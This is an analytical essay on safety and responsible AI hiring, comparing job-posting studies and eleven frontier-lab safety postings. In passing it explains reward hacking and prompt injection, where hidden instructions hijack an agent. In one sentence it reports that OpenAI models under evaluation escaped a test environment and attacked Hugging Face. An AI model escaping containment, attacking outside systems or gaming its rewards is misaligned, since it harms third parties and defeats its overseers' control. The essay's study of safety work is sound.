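That judgement also changed during the three years. In early 2024, 80,000 Hours still listed some non-safety jobs at the labs because it thought working at a successful, fast-growing company could be a good career step. Later that year, it lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise safety, so it limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Its policy is now to list no capabilities jobs at the frontier labs. Some of the older postings among the 645 may therefore be for jobs that 80,000 Hours would reject today.

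80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, written in early 2025, describes fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. The drop at OpenAI could reflect a real decline, but 80,000 Hours also became more selective about OpenAI jobs in the same period, so it would have listed fewer even if OpenAI had advertised exactly as before. The phrase "safety-relevant" may mean that the comparison already allows for this, but it is hard to be sure without a list of the jobs that 80,000 Hours rejected.

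The tighter policy might also have inflated the security figure, since security was one of the two kinds of OpenAI job that stayed on the board. But it can't be the main explanation, because the policy didn't apply to Anthropic, where 45.5% of postings had the security tag, close to the figure for the labs as a group.

Growth in the total is also an unreliable measure of how quickly the labs expanded their safety hiring. 80,000 Hours listed an average of 63 AI jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, an increase of 67%. Public concern about AI risk was growing, and there probably were more jobs. But 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it also got better at finding and adding them, and that as a non-profit it may find it easier to spot good jobs at other non-profits than at companies.

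Still, the board has one big advantage over a program that sorts job titles: a person who knows the field has judged whether each job is likely to do any good. That person can include safety jobs with uninformative titles and exclude jobs with "safety" in the title that have little to do with it. The board is most useful for learning which skills safety employers want, and much less useful for estimating safety's share of a lab's hiring.

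### Chinese labs

There is even less evidence for China. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) applies Epoch AI's approach to DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba, using postings from 23 June 2026. It covers the companies' chips, data centres, sales strategies, products, locations and experience requirements. It also tabulates which companies were recruiting in eight areas of work, from coding agents and robotics to companion chatbots and voice assistants for cars. Safety isn't one of these areas, and the article gives no figures for safety or alignment jobs.

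The article's lack of a safety category doesn't show that Chinese labs don't hire for safety, because the article doesn't report a search for such jobs that found none. Denain and Hutcheson's study of the American labs has no safety category either, and those labs certainly had safety openings. Both studies examined companies' commercial and technical strategies, and a handful of alignment jobs could easily go unmentioned among 1,604 postings.

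Counting safety jobs at Chinese labs would first require deciding which parts of each company count as the lab. Wu and colleagues left ByteDance and Alibaba out of their comparison of sales hiring because the AI teams there, Seed and Qwen, may leave sales to their parent companies. They also left out DeepSeek, partly because only one of its 47 postings was for sales. Parent companies could handle safety work too. If ByteDance handles misuse of its models through a company-wide department, a search of Seed's postings would find few safeguards jobs, while a search of all ByteDance's postings would find many unrelated to advanced AI.

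## Responsible AI jobs in the wider economy: regulation or reputation

Outside the frontier labs, employers rarely mention responsible AI in their job postings. The broadest count is *The Rise of Responsible AI Jobs* (2025), a study of 22 countries by Gallacher and Aoki at Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed.

The study classified job postings as AI postings if their descriptions included terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "natural language processing". It then measured the share of these postings that used phrases such as "responsible AI", "ethical AI", "AI governance" or "AI safety", in local languages and English. On average across the 22 countries, this share rose from almost nothing in 2019 to 0.9% in early 2025. It was 1.7% in the Netherlands, 1.2% in the UK and 1% in the US, which supplied half of the AI postings. China isn't in the data because Indeed doesn't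 operate there.

The 0.9% figure measures mentions of responsible AI in postings, not the number of jobs doing that work. A posting for a marketing manager with one line about responsible AI counts as much as one for a head of AI ethics, while a posting for an engineer who would test a lending model for bias doesn't count if the employer used none of the phrases. Hiring Lab saw similar patterns in job titles, which makes the upward trend more believable, but it didn't publish separate figures for titles.

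A second US count, by the labour-market data company Lightcast, was even lower. Bittle's *Few Employers Ask for "Ethical AI" Skills in Job Postings* reported that 0.47% of 113,568 AI postings, or roughly 530, used terms like "responsible AI" or "ethical AI", four times the share in 2019. The gap between 0.47% and 1% may be due to the counts covering different months and using different lists of phrases. In both counts, the share is tiny but has grown several times over.

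The count of AI postings is also fairly unreliable. According to the trade publication HR Dive, a later Hiring Lab report found that about a quarter of US postings that mentioned AI gave no clear context for it, and that 14% mentioned the use of AI in recruitment. If some of those employers mentioned AI only to tell applicants that software would screen them, a posting for a nurse could count as an AI posting. Such postings would make the responsible AI share look too small, or too big if the employers also promised to screen applicants with "responsible AI".

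### Why legal jobs outrank technology jobs

In the US, legal work had one of the highest shares of AI postings that mentioned responsible AI. The share was 3.5% between April 2024 and March 2025, compared with 2.3% in banking and finance, 2.3% in research and development, and 1.7% in education. Hiring Lab attributes this to the duties involved. A lawyer who summarises documents with AI still has legal and ethical obligations to meet, and a bank that assesses credit with AI has to do so fairly.

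That is plausible, but the share for lawyers is probably high partly because employers have fewer other reasons to mention AI in a legal posting. They mention AI in software postings mostly because the hire will build or use it, while one of the main reasons to mention it in a legal posting is that the hire will advise on AI rules. Suppose employers publish 1,000 AI postings for lawyers and 40,000 for software developers, and mention responsible AI in 3.5% of the first group and 0.5% of the second. The share is seven times as high for lawyers, but there are 200 responsible AI postings for developers and only 35 for lawyers.

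A search for the phrases that Hiring Lab lists could also miss many technical jobs, because employers may describe them in different words. Lawyers and compliance staff use the phrase "AI governance," while an employer may ask an engineer to "evaluate" or "monitor" a model, much as frontier labs advertise for interpretability researchers.

The contrast between "human-centred" and technical occupations is also less clear than Hiring Lab suggests. *Indeed data shows responsible AI roles are on the rise*, from the recruitment trade site Onrec, gives further US figures that put arts and entertainment (4.5%) and architecture (4.1%) above legal work. Few architecture postings are likely to mention AI, so one large employer's template could change the architecture figure a lot. In the UK, legal work ranked first (6.5%), but mathematics ranked second (3.3%). Legal work ranks high in both countries,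 so it is the most dependable part of the pattern.

### Whether national regulation explains the differences

Hiring Lab found no meaningful relationship between the strength of a country's AI legislation and the share of its job postings that mention responsible AI. If companies mention responsible AI because the law requires the work, countries with stricter laws should have higher shares. Hiring Lab measured the strength of legislation with a score from Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. It also tried other measures, including the number of AI laws passed, and found no statistically significant relationship with any of them.

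Onrec gives the correlation as 0.21, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.04, so the legislation score accounts for about 4% of the variation between countries. But the sample is very small. If the calculation included all 22 countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.23 to 0.58. A sample of that size also has slightly less than an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 at the usual significance threshold. A very strong relationship is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one could easily exist.

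Differences within the EU are better evidence that regulation isn't the only factor. The Netherlands had one of the highest shares, while Spain and Poland had relatively low ones. All three are subject to the same AI Act and the same data protection law, the GDPR, so something else must explain most of the gap. Hiring Lab suggests that Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Belgium may rank high partly because many international organisations and regulators have offices there.

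The legislation score is questionable. Hiring Lab describes the Netherlands and Sweden as having limited regulation, although the EU's AI Act covers both. The UK had the highest score, although it had no comparable general AI law. A score that leaves out the most important AI law in much of the sample is a poor measure of the rules companies face, and poor measures usually push a correlation towards zero.

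The figures are also too early for a fair test of the AI Act. They are averages for the twelve months to March 2025, when most of the Act's obligations did not yet apply. Some companies probably hired early and others waited.

The most serious difficulty with comparing countries is that laws affect hiring across borders. Hiring Lab notes that multinational companies often publish the same posting in several countries. There is good evidence for something similar in privacy work. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, analysed 1,143 US privacy job postings from summer 2025. Employers mentioned the EU's GDPR 594 times, more often than the US health privacy law HIPAA (525) or California's consumer privacy law (472). If American companies respond to the AI Act in the same way, it will raise responsible AI hiring in the US as well as the EU. A comparison would then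 find little difference, even if the Act had caused much of the increase. Hiring Lab did find that the share had risen at a fairly similar pace across countries.

None of this shows that reputation is the cause, because Hiring Lab didn't measure it. After finding that the legislation score predicted little, Hiring Lab offered reputation as one possible explanation, along with differences in political institutions and the habits of multinationals. A test might compare companies that face the same laws but different amounts of public criticism, or follow one company's postings before and after a law starts to apply to it.

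Hiring Lab's result supports only a narrow claim, that a rough score for national AI legislation did not predict how often employers in 22 countries mentioned responsible AI. Onrec went further, saying that these mentions appear "to owe more to corporate positioning than government mandates". It also said that reputation or international strategy "are driving" adoption, where Hiring Lab had written "might be driving". Hiring Lab is partly to blame. It ended the US version of its article by saying that companies seem to be addressing AI risks because of market incentives or social responsibility "rather than regulatory mandates". The UK version adds the word "only", which makes the claim more defensible.

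### AI governance as an extra duty

Companies can also respond to a new law by giving the work to existing staff, without advertising any jobs. This seems to be common in AI governance, the policies and oversight a company uses to manage its AI systems. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Jones and colleagues, 2025) draws on an IAPP survey of about 670 people in 45 countries, carried out in spring 2024. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, wrote the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Of the organisations surveyed, 77% were working on AI governance but only 8% were recruiting AI governance professionals. Privacy teams and legal and compliance teams most often led the work, each in 22% of organisations.

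The IAPP surveys people like its own members, so the true figure for privacy teams is probably lower. But the gap between 77% and 8% is so wide that a better sample would likely still show one. Outside the frontier labs, a count of responsible AI postings may therefore miss most of the people who do the work. This also weakens the regulation test further, because a strict law could create a lot of work without producing many postings.

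Yener and colleagues found signs of the same thing in job advertisements. Employers mentioned artificial intelligence in 51% of the privacy postings, and 68 job titles included "AI". Some of these were existing jobs with an added duty, such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". But a posting that mentions AI doesn't necessarily make the employee responsible for governing it. Only 16 postings mentioned the IAPP's certificate in AI governance, compared with 373 for its main privacy certificate. Yener and colleagues acknowledge that AI may now come up just as often in other professional postings, and that they can't say how many separate AI governance jobs exist because they searched only for privacy jobs.

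In the 2024 survey, North American organisations made up 65% of respondents but 91% of those with 11 to 20 people working on AI governance, while European organisations made up 24% and 4%. If local law were the main reason for these teams, Europe should have had the larger ones. But team size rises with a company's revenue, and a large American company with European customers has to follow European law too. European organisations were also better represented among the handful with 31 to 50 people on the work, so the regional gap isn't consistent across team sizes.

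Employers appear to pay more for people who combine AI governance with privacy work. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025), based on a 2025 survey of more than 1,600 people, found median salaries of $123,000 for people who worked only on privacy, $151,800 for those who worked only on AI governance, and $169,700 for those who did both. People who did both may earn more because their jobs are more senior. Technical AI governance staff at technology companies earned more than any of these groups, with a median of $221,000.

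AI governance suffers when the privacy teams it relies on shrink, and these teams are shrinking just as they take on AI. In 2024, 64% of respondents to the IAPP survey already thought their AI governance budget was too small, and 18% thought it was sufficient. ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit and security professionals, found that the median privacy team had fallen from eight people in 2025 to five, and that half of its respondents expected a smaller privacy budget within a year.

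Governance staff seem to think that politics matters. For IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), nearly 600 people in privacy, AI governance and related fields each chose the three most important of 22 risks to digital governance. The most common choice, at 24%, was that politicians and policymakers would give governance and compliance a lower priority, while 18% chose the risk that businesses would do so. If companies paid for this work mainly to protect their reputations, political neglect should worry these staff less than neglect by their employers. But the gap is small, and the question was about digital governance in general, not the respondents' own jobs.

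### Who held the early jobs

The most detailed comparison of pre-ChatGPT responsible AI job postings with the people in those jobs is Rismani and Moon's *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022), which they presented at an academic conference in 2023. Between March 2020 and March 2022, they searched LinkedIn, Indeed and SimplyHired every two months, and added postings from mailing lists and specialist job boards. They kept 79 of the 94 postings they collected, choosing those that were in industry, including non-profits, and involved putting AI ethics into practice. They coded each one for duties, qualifications and skills, and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs.

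Most of the postings fell into seven occupations:

| Occupation | Postings | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | 2 |
| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | 3 |
| Data scientist | 10 | 0 |
| Engineer | 8 | 0 |
| Manager | 7 | 5 |
| Policy analyst | 4 | 1 |
| Director | 4 | 2 |

The few others included dataset leads, data ethicists and a communications specialist. Research jobs made up almost half of the total. This could reflect the search terms, several of which were for researchers, as much as the jobs companies had.

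Like the job postings, the interviews showed that people needed to communicate well, work across disciplines and keep learning about a fast-changing field. Interviewees often described themselves as translators, because a word like "fairness" meant different things to a statistician and a lawyer.

Job postings matched practitioners' formal qualifications less well. Employers who specified a degree for managers mostly wanted a bachelor's degree or higher in a technical field such as computer science. The managers whom Rismani and Moon interviewed all had at least a master's degree, but most had studied a non-technical subject such as philosophy or media studies. Their experience also didn't cover everything in the job descriptions. For technical researchers, employers mainly asked for a PhD in computer science or a related field, but one research manager said they weren't necessarily looking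 for that and gave more weight to experience of leading research.

Employers also asked for a wider range of skills than any one person seemed to have. When hiring researchers in law, philosophy or social science, they wanted people who could also analyse data, interpret regulations, understand how AI systems work and manage relationships across the company. The people in responsible AI jobs were usually specialists in one or two disciplines who had learned to work with others. Many managers responded by building teams of people from different backgrounds. A long list of requirements in a responsible AI posting may therefore describe what the whole team needs better than it describes the person hired.

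Some parts of the job hardly appeared in the advertisements. Interviewees had to keep justifying their work to colleagues who asked why the company should pay for ethics assessments. They also described limited resources and burnout, especially at small and medium-sized companies. Many had created their own role or moved into a new one, so a search of postings would have missed some of the first people in the field.

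These contrasts come from a small sample. The interviewees may not have been hired through any of the 79 postings, and nobody checked the postings for engineers and data scientists against people in those jobs. The contrasts also do not contradict Hershbein and Kahn, whose finding was about whole states.

### What authority they had once hired

Two interview studies examined what such staff could do inside large technology companies. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people, most of whom had formal responsibility for ethics at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Nearly all of them said that outside pressure was a primary reason their jobs existed. The interviews took place shortly after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, when there were few clear rules on the ethics of AI. Their answers are stronger evidence for the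 reputation account than anything in the Indeed study, though only for these companies at that time.

Reputation and regulation were hard to separate. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Another said that as companies matured, responsibility moved from engineering managers to boards, executives and lawyers, who in some countries were legally liable for failures. A company can lose money through a scandal or a fine, and the same employee may reduce both risks.

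These staff had no clear place in the hierarchy. Their work overlapped with the work of legal, policy, research and content moderation teams, among others, and they disagreed about which executive to report to. Their colleagues' incentives also worked against them, because companies rewarded staff for revenue, product launches and user engagement. The people responsible for ethics were still trying to add some measure of ethics to annual performance reviews.

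*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reported much the same a few years later, based on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former responsible AI staff. Product teams were usually friendly and said they wanted to help, but responsible AI staff had no authority to require changes before a launch, and product managers controlled the time and money. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when changes were expensive and the deadline was close.

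Staff got around this through persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another found out who had influence in a team before presenting any results. This sometimes worked, but whether a company fixed a problem could depend on who happened to be in the room. Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships staff relied on, and an intern on one team had three bosses in three months.

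The standard of proof was also uneven. The same intern had to look for evidence that leaving a feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, and never saw evidence that strong, while product teams didn't have to show that a launch would be harmless. People who objected loudly took a personal risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection.

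Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, though those with the most serious ones may have been the least free to. It is hard to say which effect was bigger. The problems with launches and metrics are more credible because two separate studies found them.

Conditions have since improved, at least partly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry staff published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that awareness had grown and the work had become more professional and routine, but training remained limited and employer support uneven. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, so the findings mostly describe Western companies.

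Several of these sources suggest that regulation would help existing responsible AI staff. A social scientist told Ali and colleagues that unclear law made it hard to argue that the company had to take any particular step. Rismani and Moon's interviewees expected companies to invest more as regulation developed, and Deng and colleagues recommend using the prospect of regulation to encourage companies to build up their responsible AI staff. A legal duty to assess a product before launch would give these staff a reason to ask the product team to wait, which friendly colleagues and public principles had not given them. Such a duty could make them much more effective without increasing the number of job postings.

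## What the advertisements ask safety staff to do

Responsible AI staff at ordinary companies mostly had to persuade product teams to make changes. Technical safety staff at the frontier labs appear to have a more direct role, since most postings for these jobs list training, testing or monitoring the company's own models. The lists of duties don't show whether these staff can delay a launch.

### Eleven postings from three labs

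The comparison below uses eleven safety postings that were online in 2026: six from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind. Each lists its duties in full, and together they cover alignment research, evaluations, safeguards and compliance. A job advertised in several cities counts once. OpenAI doesn't date the postings on its careers page, so some of their text may have been written before 2026.

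This sample isn't random and leans heavily towards research jobs, so its proportions mean little. Anthropic's list of openings, *Join our team*, had 25 safeguards jobs in about April 2026, including a cyber threat investigator, an analyst for fraud and scams, and a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives. Only one of those 25 is in the sample. xAI, Meta and Microsoft aren't in it, so the findings may not apply to them.

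### What each kind of job produces

Alignment research is the main work in seven of the eleven postings. For example, the person hired for OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* role would run experiments on training models to follow users' intent and admit mistakes. One of the team's methods trains a model to follow its answer with a "confession", an honest report of where the answer fell short. The model might confess to making something up, or to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Other OpenAI teams would use successful methods in the models the company releases, and outside researchers could read any published results.

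The person hired as OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* would study real incidents involving agents and turn them into training material and tests. Agents are models that carry out tasks with some independence. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's files because it misread an ambiguous instruction. The hire might build a practice environment full of similar instructions and reward the model for checking before it deletes anything. The teams that train OpenAI's models would then use that environment.

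The other five alignment postings are OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* and *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training*, Anthropic's Alignment Science job, and Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) and *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026). The robustness job is a borderline case because much of it is about stopping malicious users, but the hire would do this by training the model rather than by building filters around it.

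Two postings are mainly for evaluation work. The person hired for OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* would build a realistic demonstration of an AI system going badly wrong, for instance by pursuing goals that conflict with people's wellbeing. They would then turn it into a test that colleagues can repeat on later models. The team also tries to break whole products and studies why existing protections fail. OpenAI expects the findings to influence its product launches and long-term safety plans.

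Evaluations is the best single label for OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, but only by a narrow margin. Two of the five listed duties are to build evaluations and to design red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The other three are to identify new risks and ways to study and reduce them, to set research directions, and to help write guidelines on best practice. The title, however, suggests safeguards work, and the introduction asks for new ways to reduce risk.

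The safeguards posting in the sample is Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* job. The hire would build classifiers, as well as systems to spot harm spread over several exchanges, such as a coordinated cyberattack in which each message looks innocent. They would also defend agents against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack the agent that reads it. These systems run on live products, and Anthropic's enforcement analysts are probably among the people who act on their alerts. Axios reported that one of these analysts would specialise in radiological and nuclear harms. Some safeguards jobs are closer to research. The hire for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* job would join a new team that tests protections on stored data and on a portion of live traffic before they go into the product.

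The compliance posting is Anthropic's *Research Operations, External Artifacts*. Anthropic publishes risk reports, long technical documents that explain why it considers a model safe to release under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The hire would manage their production by collecting drafts from dozens of researchers, resolving contradictions and meeting the deadline. The reports' readers include policymakers, journalists and the public.

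Much of that is documentation, but some of it could improve safety. The hire would look for gaps between Anthropic's internal findings and the draft, and would push back "when a safety argument doesn't hold together". An editor who does this well could expose a weak case for releasing a model. But Anthropic prefers candidates who can influence researchers "without direct authority", so the editor would rely on persuasion, much like responsible AI staff at other companies.

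The table shows the main kind of work in each posting, whether the listed duties or sample projects include building or running evaluations, and whether they include putting the results into the company's models or products.

| Posting | Main kind of work | Evaluations | Models or products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Science (OpenAI) | Alignment research | Yes | Yes |
| Agent Safety (OpenAI) | Alignment research | Yes | Yes |
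| Pretraining Safety (OpenAI) | Alignment research | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness & Safety Training (OpenAI) | Alignment research | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment Science (Anthropic) | Alignment research | Yes | No |
| AGI Safety and Alignment (Google DeepMind) | Alignment research | No | Yes |
| Gemini Safety Post-Training (Google DeepMind) | Alignment research | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment Research (OpenAI) | Evaluations | Yes | Yes |
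| Frontier Risk Mitigations (OpenAI) | Evaluations | Yes | No |
| Safeguards (Anthropic) | Safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| External Artifacts (Anthropic) | Compliance | No | No |

Nine of the eleven postings include evaluations, although only two are mainly for evaluation jobs. Researchers have to test a safety technique to know whether it works, so evaluation is part of almost every technical safety job.

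Eight postings list putting the work into models or products as a duty. The Frontier Risk Mitigations posting would be a ninth, but it mentions this only in its introduction. Anthropic's alignment posting is the only one for an alignment job among the seven that don't list this duty, which is a little surprising given the company's reputation for considering safety in everything it builds. Other Anthropic teams may do that work.

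### How each lab divides the work

OpenAI's Alignment Science job is in its Alignment department, while its other five safety postings are in Safety Systems. OpenAI describes the purpose of Safety Systems as releasing models responsibly. Some of its teams work close to the product, such as the one in *Researcher, Multimodal Safety*, which is responsible for safe behaviour in text, speech and images. A reader might conclude that Alignment does the research and Safety Systems prepares models for release.

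The duties don't fit that description well. OpenAI wants the Alignment Science hire to put successful methods into deployed models, while the Misalignment Research team, which is part of Safety Systems, is supposed to understand risks "far in advance of when they can pose harm". An outsider who treated Safety Systems as product work would miss some of OpenAI's most forward-looking research.

The two departments also appear to share a leader now. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, as vice president of research and safety, in July 2026. Gizmodo reports that she is also the head of alignment. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role"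 in decisions about models and launches.

This arrangement treats safety as part of building a model. Its main advantage is that a safety researcher involved in training can fix faults before they become harder to fix, which responsible AI staff elsewhere complained they couldn't do. The critics TNW describes argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Both points are plausible, and an executive responsible for research progress as well as safety does have a reason to avoid delays.

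OpenAI also divides safety work by type of risk. The Frontier Risk Mitigations job is in the Preparedness team, which sets targets for reducing severe risks across the company. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. According to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. On either account, specialists handle each risk separately. This keeps the people who assess a risk close to the engineers who can reduce it, but somebody still has to compare the risks and notice when several moderate ones add up.

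Google DeepMind has separate teams for AGI safety and Gemini safety. The AGI Safety and Alignment team aims to reduce existential and catastrophic risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and it advises the company's executives. The Gemini Safety team works on the models that Google sells today. The senior scientist it is hiring would design and ship methods for post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text.

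The split implies that severe future risks need their own staff, because product deadlines might otherwise take up those people's time. Research then has to pass from one team to another, and both postings include duties to help with this. Google DeepMind wants the AGI safety hire to work with product teams so that those teams adopt the research correctly, and the Gemini safety hire to "translate between research and production".

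All three Anthropic postings are connected to the Responsible Scaling Policy. One sample project for the alignment job is running experiments that inform the policy's design and implementation. The team also assesses models before release and prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. The safeguards engineer's work supports commitments under the policy, and the operations specialist turns the evidence into a public report.

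In this arrangement, one purpose of safety work is to justify decisions about releasing models. Experiments therefore have a definite user, and outsiders can compare the published argument with the policy. The weakness is that Anthropic writes the policy and can revise it, so it can also change what its researchers have to show. The connection is also limited, since the policy appears in only one of the six sample projects, and some of the team's topics, such as whether models have interests that deserve moral concern, have little obvious bearing on it.

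Anthropic does some of its testing of dangerous abilities within its Policy organisation. According to Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*, the team there does technical research, and its goal is to make the whole world safer. This suggests that Anthropic wants governments and other outsiders to use the team's findings, as well as its own developers.

### Two coders and three postings

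Measuring how much of each kind of work the labs advertise requires putting every posting in a category. Suppose two careful coders sort three OpenAI postings: Alignment Science, Misalignment Research and *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*. The first coder goes by the job's stated purpose and the second by what the hire would produce.

The two coders agree that Alignment Science is alignment research, but they don't agree on how to label every duty in it. One duty is to build monitoring that tells users about a model's problems while the model is running. The first coder calls this alignment research because the aim is a model that does what people intend. The second calls it safeguards work because the product is a monitor. A sceptical third coder might label part of the job capabilities work, since any AI company would pay for a model that follows instructions better and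 makes fewer things up.

The two coders classify the Misalignment Research job differently. The first chooses alignment research because the job is meant to explain how AI systems could come to pursue the wrong goals. The second chooses evaluations because three of the seven duties are to produce demonstrations, tests and automated attack tools, while only one is to research why alignment techniques fail.

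The RL/Reasoning job is the hardest to classify. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI tells applicants they will "advance the frontier of AI alignment and capabilities", so the first coder counts the job as half alignment research and half capabilities work. The second coder counts it entirely as capabilities work. The team is called RL Capabilities, OpenAI credits it with the reasoning models o1 and o3, and the posting lists no specific safety task. None of the six qualities OpenAI looks for in applicants concerns safety.

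The second coder has the better case, although the first has a reasonable reply. OpenAI's Alignment Science team also relies mainly on reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat, so the people who run this training influence how safe the models are. But many other employees do too, and a definition that includes everyone who influences safety would cover most of the company's technical staff.

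| Posting | Sorted by stated purpose | Sorted by what the hire produces |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Science | Alignment research | Alignment research |
| Misalignment Research | Alignment research | Evaluations |
| RL/Reasoning | Half alignment research, half capabilities | Capabilities |

The first coder finds 2.5 alignment research jobs and the second finds 1, but their totals for all safety work are much closer, at 2.5 and 2. Counting a job as safety work only if the posting includes at least one specific safety task would remove the remaining gap. The coders would still disagree about Misalignment Research, and it would probably be best to code each duty separately and publish the results.

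### Whether hiring is moving towards evaluations and safeguards

Some people who follow safety hiring believe that the labs are moving from open-ended research to evaluations and product safeguards. One problem with testing this is that coders can disagree about which jobs count as evaluations. Of the three jobs here, one coder put none in that category and the other put one.

Anthropic's list of openings gives the claim some support. Alongside the 25 safeguards jobs, it had two in Alignment Science, three in interpretability and three in the Frontier Red Team. But the Alignment Science posting covers several teams, while Anthropic splits safeguards work into separate postings for areas such as fraud, account abuse and cyber threats, so the gap in hires may be much smaller. The long list of safeguards jobs could also be due to growth in customers rather than a move away from research.

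The best evidence of an actual change comes from Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety team, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that the team increasingly needed people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", rather than find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. This meant more software engineering, relative to machine learning research, than one or two years earlier. Shah and Farquhar (2026) confirm in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team now focuses more on getting its work into production.

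However, this shift is towards implementation, and not particularly evaluations. Shah told Wiblin that the safety community puts too much emphasis on pre-release evaluations. He expects abilities to improve fairly smoothly, so a lab can often predict roughly what its next model will be able to do. He makes an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, which can change a lot from one version to the next. The team's hiring priorities in July 2026 were alignment of current models, stress-testing, interpretability, control of agents, and oversight of systems more capable than their supervisors, but not tests for dangerous abilities.

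OpenAI advertises jobs in both product-linked and more basic safety research, but the postings don't show whether the balance between them has changed. The Robustness & Safety Training hire would put new methods into OpenAI's main training process and its products. The Pretraining Safety hire would study how unsafe behaviour first appears in a model and look for designs that make safe behaviour the default.

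The eleven postings come from roughly one period, so they can't show a trend. A proper test would classify the duties in each lab's postings from, say, 2023 and 2026 by the same rules and compare the two years. The claim is well supported for implementation at Google DeepMind, plausible for safeguards at Anthropic and unproven for OpenAI. There is no good evidence that any of the three has cut its open-ended safety research.

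### The case for deployment-linked work

If the labs are moving in this direction, they may be right to. Shah mainly argues that his team has plenty of good ideas but struggles to implement them. Google has to produce a single Gemini model that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, such as answering quickly, following instructions and speaking many languages. A change that makes the model safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else. Even a safety technique from a good paper protects people only if someone fits it into this process.

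Shah and Farquhar give three further reasons. Current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will later speed up AI research, so progress on them should carry over. Choices made now, such as whether models reason in language people can read, may be hard to reverse. And if AI develops very quickly, the next few Gemini models might do much of the AI research, so those would be the models to align.

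Practical use can also show researchers that an idea doesn't work. The Google DeepMind team had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. When the researchers tried it on practical tasks, the results were mostly negative, so they moved most of their effort elsewhere. They later worked on probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, and helped build them into Google's protections against misuse.

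In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, TNW reported. The models were still being evaluated, so "deployment-linked" work has to cover more than public products. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly sets out protections for three stages: isolating models during research, monitoring them when staff use them internally, and preventing misuse and misalignment after public release.

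The Google DeepMind team used to accept the main argument on the other side. It avoided working on Gemini's immediate priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think current models are a better guide than they had assumed, but they could be wrong, especially about systems far more capable than their supervisors.

Some important problems also have no solution that a team could ship soon. Shah and Farquhar think a test that could catch a model deliberately deceiving its developers would be hugely important but looks intractable to build. A team that had to show results in each new model would have little reason to try. Google DeepMind still recruits for work on overseeing superhuman systems. Much of this work consists of experiments in which AI systems debate each other and a weaker judge decides who is right. If a lab stopped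 advertising jobs like that, it would be more worrying than any increase in safeguards hiring.

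## Hiring criteria and the freedom to publish

Frontier labs want strong engineers for both safety and capabilities research, and their other requirements follow no consistent pattern. The postings differ more clearly in whether they mention publishing. Of the five OpenAI and Anthropic postings compared below, all three safety postings mention research papers, and neither capabilities posting does.

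### Requirements in matched postings

Deming and Kahn found that employers differ a lot in what they ask for, so the fairest comparison is between a safety job and a capabilities job at the same company. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* job is a good match for its Alignment Science job. It is based in London, on the team that develops the company's next language models.

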